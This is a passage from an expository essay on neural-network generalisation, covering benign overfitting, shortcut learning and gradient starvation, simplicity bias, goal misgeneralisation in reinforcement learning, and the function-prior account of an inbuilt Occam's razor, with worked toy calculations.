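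The decomposition is a problem for the claim that networks generalise because they learn simple functions, since the function that fits the data is $\hat{f}_0 + \Delta$, not $\hat{f}_0$ alone. In the toy model with 100 examples, the squared norm of the weights is 0.99 with no wrong labels, 4.9 with one and 37 with ten. The model classifies new examples correctly in all three cases. The common feature alone has a squared norm of 1 and also classifies them correctly, but it does not fit the wrong labels.

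Description length also implies that no simple function, linear or not, can fit every label when many are randomly wrong. Suppose there are 50,000 examples in two classes and a random 10 per cent of the labels are wrong. Listing the wrong ones takes about 0.47 bits per example, or 23,000 bits in total. Someone who knew the inputs and the true rule could work out this list from the fitted function, so on average the function cannot have a shorter description than the list.

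A defender of Occam's razor could apply the principle to $\hat{f}_0$ alone. Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin similarly credit classical learning theory with explaining why this simple part predicts well. This is plausible in linear regression, because $\hat{f}_0$ depends on only $k^*$ strong directions, and models with few directions have low capacity. But the success of the whole model then also depends on the data having enough weak directions to keep $\Delta$ harmless.

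### The smoothest function that fits

Another defence is to claim only that training finds the simplest function that fits the labels. Belkin and colleagues took this view of double descent, and Sterkenburg and colleagues report that Belkin (2021) turned it into a general principle that doesn't specify the exact notion of smoothness. The toy problem's squared norm of 4.9 is large, but on this view that doesn't matter, because every other exact fit to the same labels has a larger one.

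For linear regression started from zero, with smoothness measured by the norm, the comparative claim is provably true. But it cannot explain why overfitting is benign in some cases and harmful in others, because the difference lies in the data. In the theorem of Bartlett and colleagues, the model is always the smallest-norm exact fit. It predicts well when the data have one strong direction and very many weak ones, and badly when the eigenvalues are $1/k^2$. Belkin accepts that the preference must suit the problem, which is a further assumption.

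Choosing the smoothest fit also differs from the traditional use of Occam's razor in statistics, which accepts some training error in exchange for a simpler model. Sterkenburg and colleagues reserve the word "regularisation" for this exchange. On the toy data, a statistician using regularisation would keep the common feature and treat the odd label as a mistake. An interpolating model fits every label, so its preference for smoothness only determines which part of the model stores the mistake.

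### The same fit on two different problems

Bartlett and colleagues' theorem assumes that the average target is a linear function of the inputs. *The Implicit Bias of Benign Overfitting* (Shamir, 2022) drops this assumption. Each input in the paper has a fixed number of ordinary features, plus a high-dimensional part that is nearly at right angles to the same part of any other example, much like the idiosyncratic features in the toy model.

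Suppose the ordinary features leave an error of $e_i$ on training example $i$, and the idiosyncratic part of that example has length $c_i$. Correcting the error through the idiosyncratic part requires weights of size $e_i/c_i$, which add $e_i^2/c_i^2$ to the squared norm. With many examples, the weights on the ordinary features therefore end up minimising

$$\sum_i \frac{e_i^2}{c_i^2}$$

instead of the plain sum of squared errors. An example with a short idiosyncratic part counts for more, because memorising it is more expensive. If the true relationship is linear, both sums lead to the same weights in the limit. Otherwise they usually do not, and Shamir argues that exactly linear relationships are rare in practice.

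In one of his examples, the only ordinary feature is a number $x$ drawn uniformly from an interval around zero, and the target is $e^x$. The squared length of the idiosyncratic part is also about $e^x$. If the interval runs from −1 to 1, the best linear model gives $x$ a weight of about 1.10, but in the smallest-norm exact fit this weight tends to zero as the data grow. Dividing by $e^x$ cancels the relationship between $x$ and the target, so the model makes no use of the only useful feature and memorises everything. This can happen even when the covariance of the inputs is ideal for benign overfitting.

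Shamir also shows that predicting well under one loss can rule out predicting well under another. A model that fits every target exactly has zero training loss under squared error, absolute error and many other losses, so the smallest-norm exact fit is the same for all of them. But the best prediction is the mean of the possible targets under squared error and the median under absolute error, so the same fit cannot be best for both when the mean and median differ.

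Suppose the target is 1 nine times out of ten and 11 otherwise, and the inputs don't indicate which. The mean is 2 and the median is 1. The smallest-norm exact fit predicts about 2 on new examples, which is the best prediction under squared error. Its average absolute error is 1.8, compared with 1.0 for predicting the median. The smallest-norm fit is the same function whichever error is used, so a preference for small norms can't give the best predictions under both.

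Classification is more forgiving, since only the sign of the output matters. Shamir proved that, under similar conditions, the widest-margin classifier has ordinary weights $v$ that minimise the average of

$$\frac{\max(0,\; 1 - y\,x\cdot v)^2}{c^2},$$

where $x$ now stands for the ordinary features, $y$ for the label and $c$ for the length of the idiosyncratic part. This penalises outputs that have the wrong sign or are too small. It is not always a good substitute for counting mistakes, but it often leads to the right signs. If a linear boundary separates the true classes, overfitting is benign for nearly any distribution of the ordinary features, at least up to some positive rate of wrong labels. With stronger assumptions, such as a mixture of symmetric distributions, it is benign at any rate below one half, as in the toy model.

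### Networks that do not fit the noise

Some overparameterised networks do not fit their training labels exactly, even after very long training. Boursier and Flammarion (2024) studied regression with a linear target and random noise in *Simplicity Bias and Optimization Threshold in Two-Layer ReLU Networks*. They proved that with enough examples and small starting weights, a network of any width is likely to end up close to an ordinary least-squares fit, so it learns the linear pattern without fitting the noise.

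The hidden units soon line up along a few directions, as in the networks that Lyu and colleagues studied, which leaves the network too inflexible to fit the noise. But when there are few examples relative to the number of dimensions, the units can line up along many directions, and the network may stay flexible enough to fit every training label, including the wrong ones.

Here the whole learned function is nearly linear, so Occam's razor describes it better than it describes an interpolating model. But the proof requires symmetric inputs that stay away from the boundary where the target changes sign, and it requires the number of examples to grow faster than the cube of the number of dimensions. Boursier and Flammarion accept that networks interpolate on typical classification tasks. They suggest their result is more relevant to models that generate images by removing noise, which seem to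 stop memorising their training images once the training set is large enough.

### Comparison with an explicit penalty

If gradient descent had the best possible preference, adding a penalty to the loss would not improve its predictions. Stark and Steinberger (2025), in *Implicit vs. Explicit Regularization for High-Dimensional Gradient Descent*, tested this for linear regression, comparing plain gradient descent with gradient descent on a loss that includes $\frac{\lambda}{2}\|w\|^2$. They assumed that the true weights are random and equally likely to point in any direction. The best penalty is then

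$$\lambda^* = \frac{\sigma^2}{\tau^2}\cdot\frac{p}{m},$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise, $\tau^2$ is the average squared norm of the true weights and $p$ is the number of features. Noisier targets, or more features per example, call for a larger penalty. Without noise the best penalty is zero.

In a simulation with 1,000 features and 500 examples, the test error of plain gradient descent fell at first and then rose as the model began to fit the noise. With the best penalty added to the loss, the error fell throughout training. Stark and Steinberger proved that this error approaches that of optimally tuned ridge regression, the exact minimiser of the penalised loss. Plain gradient descent never reaches this level except in trivial cases, even if stopped at the best time. But they cite a result by Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani that, under similar assumptions, the error of plain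 gradient descent at the best stopping time is at most 1.69 times that of ridge regression.

The implicit preference is therefore useful but not optimal when the targets are noisy, and training to an exact fit can lose part of the benefit. However, the assumption about the true weights removes any special link between strong directions and useful ones, and the account based on shared features relies on such a link. Stark and Steinberger note that their results can fail if the true weights lie along the strongest direction in the inputs.

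The toy model with a strong common feature is close to that case, and a penalty makes little difference there. With 100 examples, one of them wrongly labelled, and 10,000 weak directions, adding $\frac{1}{2}\|w\|^2$ to the total loss reduces the random contribution of the memorised weights from about 0.02 to 0.01, but it also reduces the contribution of the common feature from 0.970 to 0.961. If one new label in 100 is also wrong, the ideal output is 0.98, and the two changes almost cancel in the squared error.

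## What happens when the dominant feature is missing or reversed in new data

In every calculation so far, the common feature predicted the labels of new examples as reliably as those of the training examples. Gradient descent gives a feature a large weight if it predicts the training labels and dominates the average gradient, but the model generalises only if the feature also predicts the labels in the new data. It usually does when the training and test sets come from the same source, because a feature that agrees with thousands of training labels rarely does so by chance. If the sets come from different sources, the feature may be a shortcut, meaning that it predicts the labels in training but not where people later use the model.

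*Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues, 2020) discusses a chess book in which red arrows mark the best moves. A network could fit the book by learning chess or by learning to follow the arrows, but following arrows is useless in a game without them. Researchers call features like the arrows shortcuts or spurious features, though *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) points out that "shortcut" has no agreed formal definition.

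### Two shared features of different strength

Suppose each of 100 training examples has an idiosyncratic feature of size 1 and two common features, one of size 1 and one of size 0.3. Both common features always have the same sign as the label. If each idiosyncratic weight ends at $a$, the common weights end at $100a$ and $30a$, and a perfect fit requires

$$a + 100a + 9a = 1.$$

The stronger feature therefore contributes 100/110, or 0.91, to the output on a new example, and the weaker one contributes 9/110, or 0.08. Without the stronger feature in the training data, the weaker one would have contributed 0.90. The weaker feature predicts the labels just as well in both cases, but the stronger feature removes most of the error before the network has learned much from the weaker one.

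If both features predict the label of a new example, the output is 0.99. If the stronger feature is missing, the output is only 0.08, which has the correct sign, but a little noise could flip it. If the stronger feature is reversed, the output is −0.83, which is wrong.

More data of the same kind would not help, since the contributions would be 0.92 and 0.08 even with a million examples. But a few examples with the stronger feature reversed help a great deal. The table shows the effect of reversing it in some of the 100 training examples when the model still fits all the labels exactly.

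| Training examples with the stronger feature reversed | Contribution of the stronger feature | Contribution of the weaker feature | Output on a new example with the stronger feature reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.91 | 0.08 | −0.83 |
| 2 | 0.53 | 0.44 | −0.09 |
| 3 | 0.44 | 0.53 | 0.09 |
| 10 | 0.18 | 0.77 | 0.58 |

Three counterexamples are enough for the model to give the right answer, but only at the end of training. Even with ten counterexamples, the average gradient at the start increases the stronger feature's weight at a rate of 0.8 and the weaker feature's at 0.3. The model relies on the stronger feature until it fits the other 90 examples fairly well. After that, the counterexamples account for most of the remaining gradient.

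*Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) gives a condition that compares these initial rates. If the shortcut has size $\beta_s$ and agrees with the label in a share $\alpha$ of the examples, and the reliable feature has size $\beta_c$, the shortcut is ahead when

$$\beta_s(2\alpha - 1) > \beta_c.$$

In experiments with a linear model on artificial data, the model's behaviour on the counterexamples changed where this condition predicted. In the example above, more than 35 of the 100 examples must be counterexamples to keep the shortcut from leading at the start of training, but three are enough by the end. The length of training can therefore determine which feature the model uses.

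### Networks that ignore useful features

*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) tested whether networks prefer simple features to complicated ones that are equally predictive. It counted a feature as simpler if a decision boundary needs fewer straight pieces to use it. A linear feature needs one piece, because a single threshold separates the classes. A 5-slab feature needs four, because its values fall in five separate intervals that alternate between the classes.

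Their main artificial dataset had one linear feature and 49 5-slab features, each of which predicted the label perfectly. After training, they replaced one group of features' values with those from randomly chosen examples, which removed the connection with the label. The networks' ability to separate the classes fell to chance when they did this to the linear feature, but didn't change when they did it to all the slabs at once. The results were the same with 249 slab features, and for fully connected, convolutional and sequential networks. Networks trained on the same number of examples without the linear feature reached 100 per cent accuracy, so the slabs were not too hard to learn.

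In a version with images, each example was a handwritten digit stacked on a CIFAR-10 photograph. One class paired the digit 0 with cars, and the other paired the digit 1 with trucks. Four standard image networks relied entirely on the digits, although one, GoogLeNet, reached 95.4 per cent accuracy when trained on the photographs alone. *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* (2024) ran a similar experiment with ResNet-18, and the trained network's predictions matched the digit labels about 99 per cent of the time.

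The shared-gradient account does not obviously apply here, because every example has the slab features as well as the linear one. The simplest case is a 3-slab feature, where one class lies in the middle and the other lies on both sides. Examples on the left and right push a weight in opposite directions. If the two sides are equally common, these pushes cancel while the weights are small. A feature can therefore be present in every example and still have almost no effect on the average gradient. Shah and colleagues proved that, in a network with one hidden layer, training makes the weights on a linear feature roughly $\sqrt{d}$ times as large as those on a 3-slab feature, where $d$ is the number of inputs.

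In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) proved a more general version for very wide networks. If training converges, the features are independent within each class, and only one feature separates the classes with a single threshold, the network ends up relying on that feature alone. They also found that networks trained on two collections of photographs depended on only a few directions in the inputs, even though the other directions contained enough information to classify the images accurately.

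*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) gives a theorem about how a network learns a shortcut instead of a rule. Each input is 1 or −1. The label depends on whether the first two inputs are equal, and a third input agrees with the label in most examples. Neither of the first two inputs predicts the label by itself, so the gradients on their weights largely cancel at first, while the weight on the third grows exponentially. As the network becomes confident about the majority of examples, learning slows, and the network hardly learns the rule. When exceptions are rare enough, the trained network is almost always right if the third input agrees with the label and almost always wrong if it does not. This happens even when the network has about as many examples as it would need to learn the rule without the shortcut.

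The proof requires the share of exceptions to shrink as the number of inputs grows. LaBonte and Muthukumar report preliminary evidence that, when the share is fixed, the network keeps the shortcut but eventually also learns the rule, in a separate group of hidden units. This agrees with the table above, where a small but constant share of counterexamples changes the outcome late in training.

### Gradient starvation

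Gradient starvation occurs when one feature reduces the error and so leaves too little gradient for the network to learn others. The term comes from *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), which applied it to frequent features that slow the learning of rarer ones. Under the formal definition given by Pezeshki and colleagues, feature 1 starves feature 2 if strengthening feature 1 lowers the trained network's response to feature 2. They proved that this happens when a network wide enough to be almost linear in its parameters is trained with the logistic loss on two features of unequal strength that occur together. The two-feature example also meets the definition, because the weaker feature's contribution falls from 0.90 to 0.08 as the stronger one grows from 0 to 1.

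They also tested ordinary networks on Colored MNIST, where the task is to tell the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. In this dataset, 25 per cent of the labels are wrong, so a network that uses only shape can be right at most 75 per cent of the time. The digit's colour agreed with the label 90 per cent of the time in one half of the training data and 80 per cent in the other, but only 10 per cent of the time in the test set. A network trained in the usual way reached 91.1 per cent accuracy in training and 23.7 per cent in the test. A network trained on grey images reached 73.0 per cent in the test.

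This result shows how much damage a reversed feature can do, but it is weak evidence of a bias towards simple features. Colour was the better predictor in the training data, so any method optimised only for accuracy on such data would have used it.

To counter starvation, Pezeshki and colleagues replaced weight decay with a penalty on large outputs, which keeps the network from becoming very confident because of one feature. Test accuracy rose to 68.4 per cent, and the network learned to use shape as well as colour. However, they chose the penalty's settings with access to the test conditions, which they acknowledge is not generally possible. The penalty would not help in the two-feature example if there were no counterexamples, because all the training examples would then be alike and the penalty would scale down the whole output without changing the balance between the two features.

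The task on CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs, was to tell blond hair from dark. Only 0.85 per cent of the training images showed blond men. The ordinary network averaged 94.61 per cent accuracy but reached only 40.35 per cent on blond men, its worst group. A version of the penalty tuned separately for each hair colour raised worst-group accuracy to 83.24 per cent and lowered average accuracy to 91.64 per cent. Cues correlated with gender improved accuracy over the whole dataset but reduced it for the people they did not fit.

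### How predictive a feature is and how easily a network can use it

A network might rely on a shortcut because the shortcut predicts the training labels better, as colour does in Colored MNIST, or because it is easier to extract. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) separated these two properties, calling them predictivity and availability. The researchers generated inputs from two hidden numbers, which served as the features. The more reliable feature gave the right label 90 per cent of the time, and they varied how reliable the other was and how strongly it appeared in the input. They measured how much more each network relied on the less reliable feature than the statistically best classifier would.

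When the two features were equally reliable, networks preferred the more available one. When the shortcut was right only 85 per cent of the time but was 64 times as strong, they still relied on it too much, and deeper networks did so more. In an image version, the two features were the colours of a circle and a square, and the larger shape's colour was more available. ResNet-18 was biased towards that colour even when it was less reliable.

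Linear models showed little of this bias, which seems to conflict with the two-feature calculation. But Hermann and colleagues gave the linear model 3,200 examples built from only two features, with overlapping classes. The model cannot fit every label, and there is a single best linear classifier, which does not change with the units of a feature. In the two-feature calculation, the solution that gradient descent reaches does depend on the units.

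Hermann and colleagues also offer a theoretical explanation of why ReLU networks are biased and linear networks are not. The explanation relies on several approximations, and the difference first appears in the ninth derivative of their measure of sensitivity. It therefore supports the direction of the bias but does little to explain why the bias is so large in experiments.

Hermann and colleagues found the same effect in photographs. In the Waterbirds dataset, a network has to recognise the kind of bird, but the background usually indicates it too. As the background became more predictive in training, networks relied on it much more than the best classifier would. When the researchers removed colour or patches from the background, or made the bird larger, the networks became more accurate on birds in front of the wrong background.

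### An agent that runs to the right

Similar failures occur in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards instead of labels. In the video game CoinRun, the player has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent that was rewarded only for reaching the coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin to a random place, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end. It still avoided the obstacles, so it had kept its skills but used them to pursue something other than the coin.

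The coin in training was always next to a wall, so the agent could also have learned to go to the wall. Langosco and colleagues tested this by letting the agent pass through the wall. In all 114 cases where it reached the wall, it kept going right. In another experiment, an agent had learned to find a yellow line in a maze. Given a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, it followed colour instead of shape, choosing the gem in 89 per cent of 102 trials.

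Later work supports the result. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated it independently. In *CoinRun* (2023), a trained agent collected the displaced coin in 59.13 per cent of levels, compared with 55.50 per cent for a program that made random moves to the right. The coin often lies on the way, so the share of coins collected is weak evidence of whether the agent is looking for them.

As in the two-feature example, a small amount of variety had a large effect. Placing the coin at random in just 2 per cent of training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour in the test. In the replication, varying the coin's position within the last fifth of the level was enough. Variety was less effective in a maze where the reward, a piece of cheese, was always near the upper right corner. The agent kept heading for the corner until the cheese could appear anywhere in quite a large region.

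Shared gradients are a plausible explanation, because moving right brings the agent closer to the reward in every training level. But the experiments did not measure gradients, and Langosco and colleagues suggest other reasons why an agent might learn a substitute goal, such as progress towards that goal being more frequent than the reward.

### When the simpler feature does not win

Some recent results count against the idea that the simplest feature always wins. In *To Use or not to Use Muon*, Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026) added a bright pixel to each handwritten digit, whose position revealed the label. A single pixel is a simpler feature than the shape of a digit if simplicity means using few inputs. But when the two disagreed, a convolutional network trained with stochastic gradient descent followed the digit more often than the pixel.

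They compared stochastic gradient descent with Muon, an optimiser that evens out the size of updates across different directions in a layer's weights. The network trained with Muon relied more on the pixel. As they made the pixel brighter, stochastic gradient descent lost its advantage, and Muon gave better accuracy on digits without the pixel. Whether a preference for the dominant feature helps therefore depends on which feature is dominant, and this can change with the brightness of a pixel.

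Networks can also learn two features at once. *The Low-Hanging Fruit Prior and sloped valleys in the loss landscape*, a forum post, describes a network trained on images that each combined a digit with a pattern, both of which indicated the label. The two features were similarly complex, and the network learned them at similar rates. In the toy model, two common features of size 1 likewise contribute about 0.50 each. The complete neglect of one feature that Shah and colleagues observed therefore seems to require a large difference between the features. The amount of data also matters. In experiments by Marty and colleagues, networks switched from colour to shape as the dataset grew.

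Pretraining on large and varied data does not remove the problem. Hermann and colleagues found that networks pretrained on ImageNet also relied too much on backgrounds. Morwani and colleagues note that large pretrained models do learn many features, but further training on a small dataset may use only some of them. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025) reports a shortcut that links recurring sentence structures with subject areas in language models that had gone through many rounds of training and alignment. These findings show that large models have shortcuts, but not that starvation causes them. The experiments on small networks address that question more directly.

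### Two readings of the failures

Shah and colleagues criticise earlier work for presenting only the benefits of simplicity bias. In their experiments, this bias makes networks fail when a simple feature changes, and makes them easy to fool with small perturbations, much like the networks that average features within each class. If a bias sometimes leads to good predictions and sometimes to bad ones, it cannot by itself explain why networks generally predict well.

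When the training and test data come from the same distribution, the dominant features are predictive in both. Pezeshki and colleagues conjecture that in this case gradient starvation "naturally protects the network from overfitting", because it leads the network to neglect the other features. They regard this as support for the Occam's razor explanation of generalisation, but only when the two distributions match.

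In the two-feature example, when only the weaker common feature is present, the idiosyncratic feature of each example accounts for 0.10 of the output on that example. Adding the stronger common feature reduces this to 0.01, so the model memorises less. However, the model also learns less from the weaker common feature, which does no harm as long as the stronger one remains reliable.

The account based on shared dominant features predicts the failures on changed data, so they are no objection to it. They do count against the more general claim that networks predict well because simple functions tend to be right. In the chess book, following the arrows is the simpler rule and fits every page, but a player can't use it in a game without arrows.

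One experiment by Shah and colleagues is harder for the defenders to set aside, because the training and test data came from the same distribution. The linear feature was now noisy and could predict only 95 per cent of labels correctly, while each of the 7-slab features was perfectly reliable. Fully connected networks still relied only on the linear feature. They fitted 98 to 100 per cent of the training labels but reached only 94 to 95 per cent accuracy on new examples, so they must have memorised most of the training examples that the linear feature misclassified. The same kinds of network reached 100 per cent accuracy on new examples when trained without the linear feature.

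The dataset is artificial, and Shah and colleagues do not claim that every version of stochastic gradient descent would fail on it. But it shows that a feature's reliability in new data is a matter of degree. A network can predict well using a dominant feature that is right 95 per cent of the time in new data, and still do worse than if the feature had never been in the data.

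## Whether the preference comes from gradient descent or from the network itself

Chatterjee's account attributes the preference for shared features to what happens during training. A rival explanation attributes it to the network before training. On this view, randomly chosen parameters compute simple functions far more often than complicated ones. Almost any method of finding parameters that fit the data would then tend to find a simple function, and gradient descent would just be a fast one.

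One way to separate the two explanations is to draw random parameters, without gradient descent, until some fit the training data. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues, 2025) calls this procedure Guess & Check. If it finds networks that predict as well as trained ones, generalisation doesn't depend on averaging gradients.

### Random weights in the toy model

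Suppose we draw the six weights of the toy model independently from a standard normal distribution, and keep a draw only if it classifies all four examples of the first toy dataset correctly. The model classifies example $i$ correctly when $w_i + w_6 > 0$, where $w_6$ is the common weight. It therefore fits all four examples when $-w_6$ is smaller than each of $w_1, \dots, w_4$. These five numbers have the same distribution, so $-w_6$ is the smallest in one draw out of five. To classify the test example correctly as well, $-w_6$ must also be smaller than $w_5$, which makes it the smallest of six numbers and happens in one draw out of six. Among the draws that fit the training data, the share that also gets the test example right is

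$$\frac{1/6}{1/5} = \frac{5}{6}.$$

On the second toy dataset, where the examples have nothing in common, the draws that fit are right about the test example only half the time.

Random sampling therefore favours the shared feature too, although it uses no gradients. A large common weight fits all four examples at once, whereas the idiosyncratic weights would each have to come out right separately. With 100 examples that share a feature, one draw in 101 fits them all, and 99 per cent of the draws that fit also classify a new example correctly. With 100 examples that share nothing, only one draw in $2^{100}$ fits. The strength of the feature matters for sampling as it does for gradient descent. If the common feature has size 0.1, only 51 per cent of the draws that fit the four examples classify the test example correctly.

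With squared loss, starting gradient descent from standard normal weights gives exactly the same distribution of final weights as drawing random weights that fit the data, because gradient descent never changes the component of the weights at right angles to the training inputs. On the first toy dataset, either procedure gives the test output the correct sign about 77 per cent of the time. Gradient descent from zero always gets the sign right, because it has no random starting weights to disturb the prediction. In this model, the advantage of gradient descent over sampling comes entirely from starting near zero.

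### The function prior

The function prior is the probability that a network with randomly drawn parameters computes a given function $f$. If $f_\theta$ is the function that the network computes with parameters $\theta$, and $P_{\text{par}}$ is the distribution of the starting parameters, then

$$P(f) = \int \mathbb{1}[f_\theta = f]\, P_{\text{par}}(\theta)\, d\theta,$$

where the indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 when the two functions are the same and 0 otherwise.

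*Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2025) measured the prior using Boolean functions, which take a list of zeros and ones and return a zero or a one. There are 128 possible lists of length seven, so a Boolean function of seven variables is a table of 128 answers. There are $2^{128}$ such functions, about $3 \times 10^{38}$. If they were all equally likely, each would have a probability of about $3 \times 10^{-39}$.

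Written in a fixed order, the answers form a string of 128 bits. Mingard and colleagues estimated the Kolmogorov complexity of each string by a method based on Lempel-Ziv compression, which reads through a string and builds a dictionary of the distinct patterns it contains. For a string of $n$ bits, the complexity is

$$K = \log_2 n \cdot \frac{N_{\text{forwards}} + N_{\text{backwards}}}{2},$$

where the two counts are the numbers of dictionary entries when one reads the string in each direction. The method sets the complexity of a constant string to $\log_2 n$, which is 7 for 128 bits. The most complex strings in their samples scored about 179. That is more than 128 because the method exaggerates high complexities.

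Earlier work by Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis had found that the function prior obeys, approximately, the upper bound

$$P(f) \lesssim 2^{-aK(f)+b},$$

where the constants $a$ and $b$ do not depend on $f$. The bound resembles a theorem about random computer programs. If someone types random bits, a particular ten-bit program comes up once in 1,024 attempts, and every extra bit halves its chances, so outputs with short programs are common. A neural network is not a general-purpose computer, so the theorem does not apply to it directly, and the evidence for the bound in networks comes mainly from measurement.

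*Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the same study, describes a proven result for a very simple network, a single neuron with no constant term. When the neuron's weights are random, its table of answers is equally likely to contain any possible number of ones. With seven variables, the function that always returns 0 therefore has a probability of 1/128, compared with $2^{-128}$ if all functions were equally likely.

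The bound allows a simple function to be rare. With five variables, the function whose answers are 1001 repeated eight times returns 1 exactly when the last two variables are equal. It has a short description but never appeared in $10^8$ random draws. Neither variable predicts the answer by itself, so the function resembles the rule that LaBonte and Muthukumar's network hardly learned when a shortcut was available. So random sampling and gradient descent can both disfavour a function that is simple by description length. When Mingard and colleagues trained networks on 16 of the 32 possible inputs, the networks did not generalise very well on this function. On parity, which depends on whether the number of ones is even or odd, they did worse than random guessing. With seven variables and 100 training examples, the networks generalised well on both kinds of function.

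### Why the strength of the preference matters

A preference for simple functions may be very strong and still not strong enough, because complicated functions are so numerous. The number of functions with complexity $K$ grows roughly as $2^K$. If the prior falls as $2^{-\alpha K}$, the total probability of all functions with complexity $K$ is proportional to

$$2^K \cdot 2^{-\alpha K} = 2^{(1-\alpha)K}.$$

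When $\alpha = 1$, the two effects cancel and every level of complexity is equally likely. When $\alpha = 0.9$, a given function is about $10^{27}$ times less likely than one that is 100 bits simpler. But the more complex level contains $2^{100}$ times as many functions, so a random network is about 1,000 times more likely to compute a function from that level than from the simpler one.

Mingard and colleagues therefore argue that networks prefer simple functions just strongly enough to cancel the growth in the number of functions as complexity increases. A network with such a prior can still learn a complicated function when the data require it, but complicated functions do not overwhelm simple ones merely because there are more of them.

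### Weakening the preference

Earlier studies had shown that networks with a bias towards simple functions generalise, but researchers could hardly vary the bias, so some other property of the networks might have been responsible. Mingard and colleagues varied it by using tanh units, whose output follows a smooth S-shaped curve, and changing $\sigma_w$, the standard deviation of the normal distribution from which they drew the starting weights. When $\sigma_w$ is large and the network has many layers, small differences between inputs grow from layer to layer, so the network gives similar inputs increasingly unrelated outputs. In the limit of infinite width, infinite depth and very large weights, all functions become equally likely. With ReLU units, the prior over functions barely changes with $\sigma_w$.

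Their main network had ten hidden layers of 40 units each, enough to represent every Boolean function of seven variables. They drew its parameters $10^8$ times for each setting. With $\sigma_w = 1$, all levels of complexity were roughly equally likely, and the prior closely followed a curve on which the most common function appears about once in 90 draws. With $\sigma_w = 8$, they estimated that the simplest functions were still about $10^{25}$ times as likely as the average function. Even so, each would appear only about once in 30 trillion draws, and nearly all random networks computed complicated functions.

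They then trained networks of both kinds on target functions of varying complexity. For each target, they trained 1,000 networks from different starting weights, each on 64 of the 128 possible inputs. Training stopped when a network fitted all 64 examples, and the other 64 inputs served as the test set. There are $2^{64}$, or about $2 \times 10^{19}$, ways to assign outputs to the test inputs. A learner that chose among them at random would get half the test inputs right on average.

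On simple targets, the networks with $\sigma_w = 1$ generalised much better than those with $\sigma_w = 8$. The function that the networks with $\sigma_w = 1$ learned most often was typically simpler than the target, while the networks with $\sigma_w = 8$ typically learned more complicated ones. The preference for simplicity reduced test error less as the targets became more complicated, and on very complicated targets both kinds of network did badly.

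In another experiment, the training set contained 100 of the 128 inputs. Among 10,000 sampled solutions, none from the networks with $\sigma_w = 8$ had a complexity below about 70, and none from the networks with $\sigma_w = 1$ had a complexity above about 70. Mingard and colleagues also discarded every solution above a complexity limit. Once the limit was high enough to include the target, raising it further hardly affected the test error with $\sigma_w = 1$, because these networks rarely produced the newly permitted functions. The error rose steadily with the limit for a learner that chose at random among all the permitted functions that fitted the data.

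### Images and larger inputs

Mingard and colleagues looked for the same pattern in images by training fully connected networks on 1,000 handwritten digits or 5,000 CIFAR-10 photographs. Test error rose with $\sigma_w$ and with the number of layers. They measured complexity by the share of images whose classification changes when the pixels are altered slightly, which indicates how densely the decision boundaries are packed. By this measure, random networks with $\sigma_w = 2$ were much more likely to compute complicated functions than those with $\sigma_w = 1$. When 25 or 50 per cent of the digits had corrupted labels, which makes the target more complicated, the networks more strongly biased towards simple functions lost part of their advantage.

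These results agree with the Boolean experiment, but the evidence is weaker. The systems were too large for a full calculation of which functions the networks should learn. The training sets were also small, and the networks lacked the convolutional layers that image classifiers normally use.

In the journal's *Peer Review File*, one referee called the seven-variable setting "extremely unrealistic". Mingard and colleagues replied that they had deliberately simplified the problem, as physicists do when they study magnetism with the Ising model. Even in the small system, $2^{64}$ functions fit the data, so the question of why a network arrives at a particular one still arises in full. They also added an experiment with 128 variables, in which an ordinary network generalised on simple targets but not on complicated ones, and networks with slightly larger $\sigma_w$ did not generalise at all.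 The experiment answers the objection about the number of variables, but it does not show whether photographs and text behave like Boolean functions.

Another referee suggested that theories of infinitely wide networks had already largely answered the question. According to these theories, such networks generalise when a few of the patterns they learn most easily are enough to describe the target. The researchers replied that the theories can be used to calculate the error but do not explain why those patterns match the target. Their own explanation still requires real targets to be simple, which is a claim about the data rather than the networks.

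### Whether training behaves like sampling

The function prior describes random networks, whereas practitioners use trained ones. If training merely picked a random parameter setting from among those that fit a training set $S$, the probability of ending at a function $f$ would follow from Bayes' rule:

$$P(f \mid S) = \frac{P(f)}{P(S)} \quad \text{if } f \text{ fits } S, \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise.}$$

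$P(S)$ is the probability that a random network fits $S$. The data rule out the functions that do not fit $S$, and the prior determines the relative probabilities of the rest.

Suppose a function disagrees with the target on ten of the 128 inputs. If the training set is a random half of the inputs, the function fits it only when all ten disagreements fall in the other half, which happens about once in 1,500 times. So, averaged over training sets, training will end at this function about as often as at the target only if its prior probability is about 1,500 times the target's. If each extra bit of complexity halves the prior, the function has to be about 10.5 bits simpler than the target. This explains how a network with a strong bias can settle on a function that is simpler than the target but wrong about some inputs.

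Mingard and colleagues used this reasoning to predict the complexity of the functions that networks learn in training. For each level of complexity, they multiplied the total prior probability by the chance that the most accurate functions at that level would fit the training data. The predictions agreed well with the training results for both values of $\sigma_w$, across targets and training set sizes. The calculation is crude because it represents each level by only five functions, but using one or 50 made little difference. The calculation doesn't use gradients, so its success is good evidence that the network's prior largely determines how complicated the learned functions are in this small system.

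Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues had earlier compared training with sampling on more familiar data in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020). The tasks included classifying handwritten digits, images of clothing and film reviews. For each experiment, they typically trained between 10,000 and a million networks on the same training set. They then counted how often each function appeared, treating two networks as computing the same function if their labels matched on every test example.

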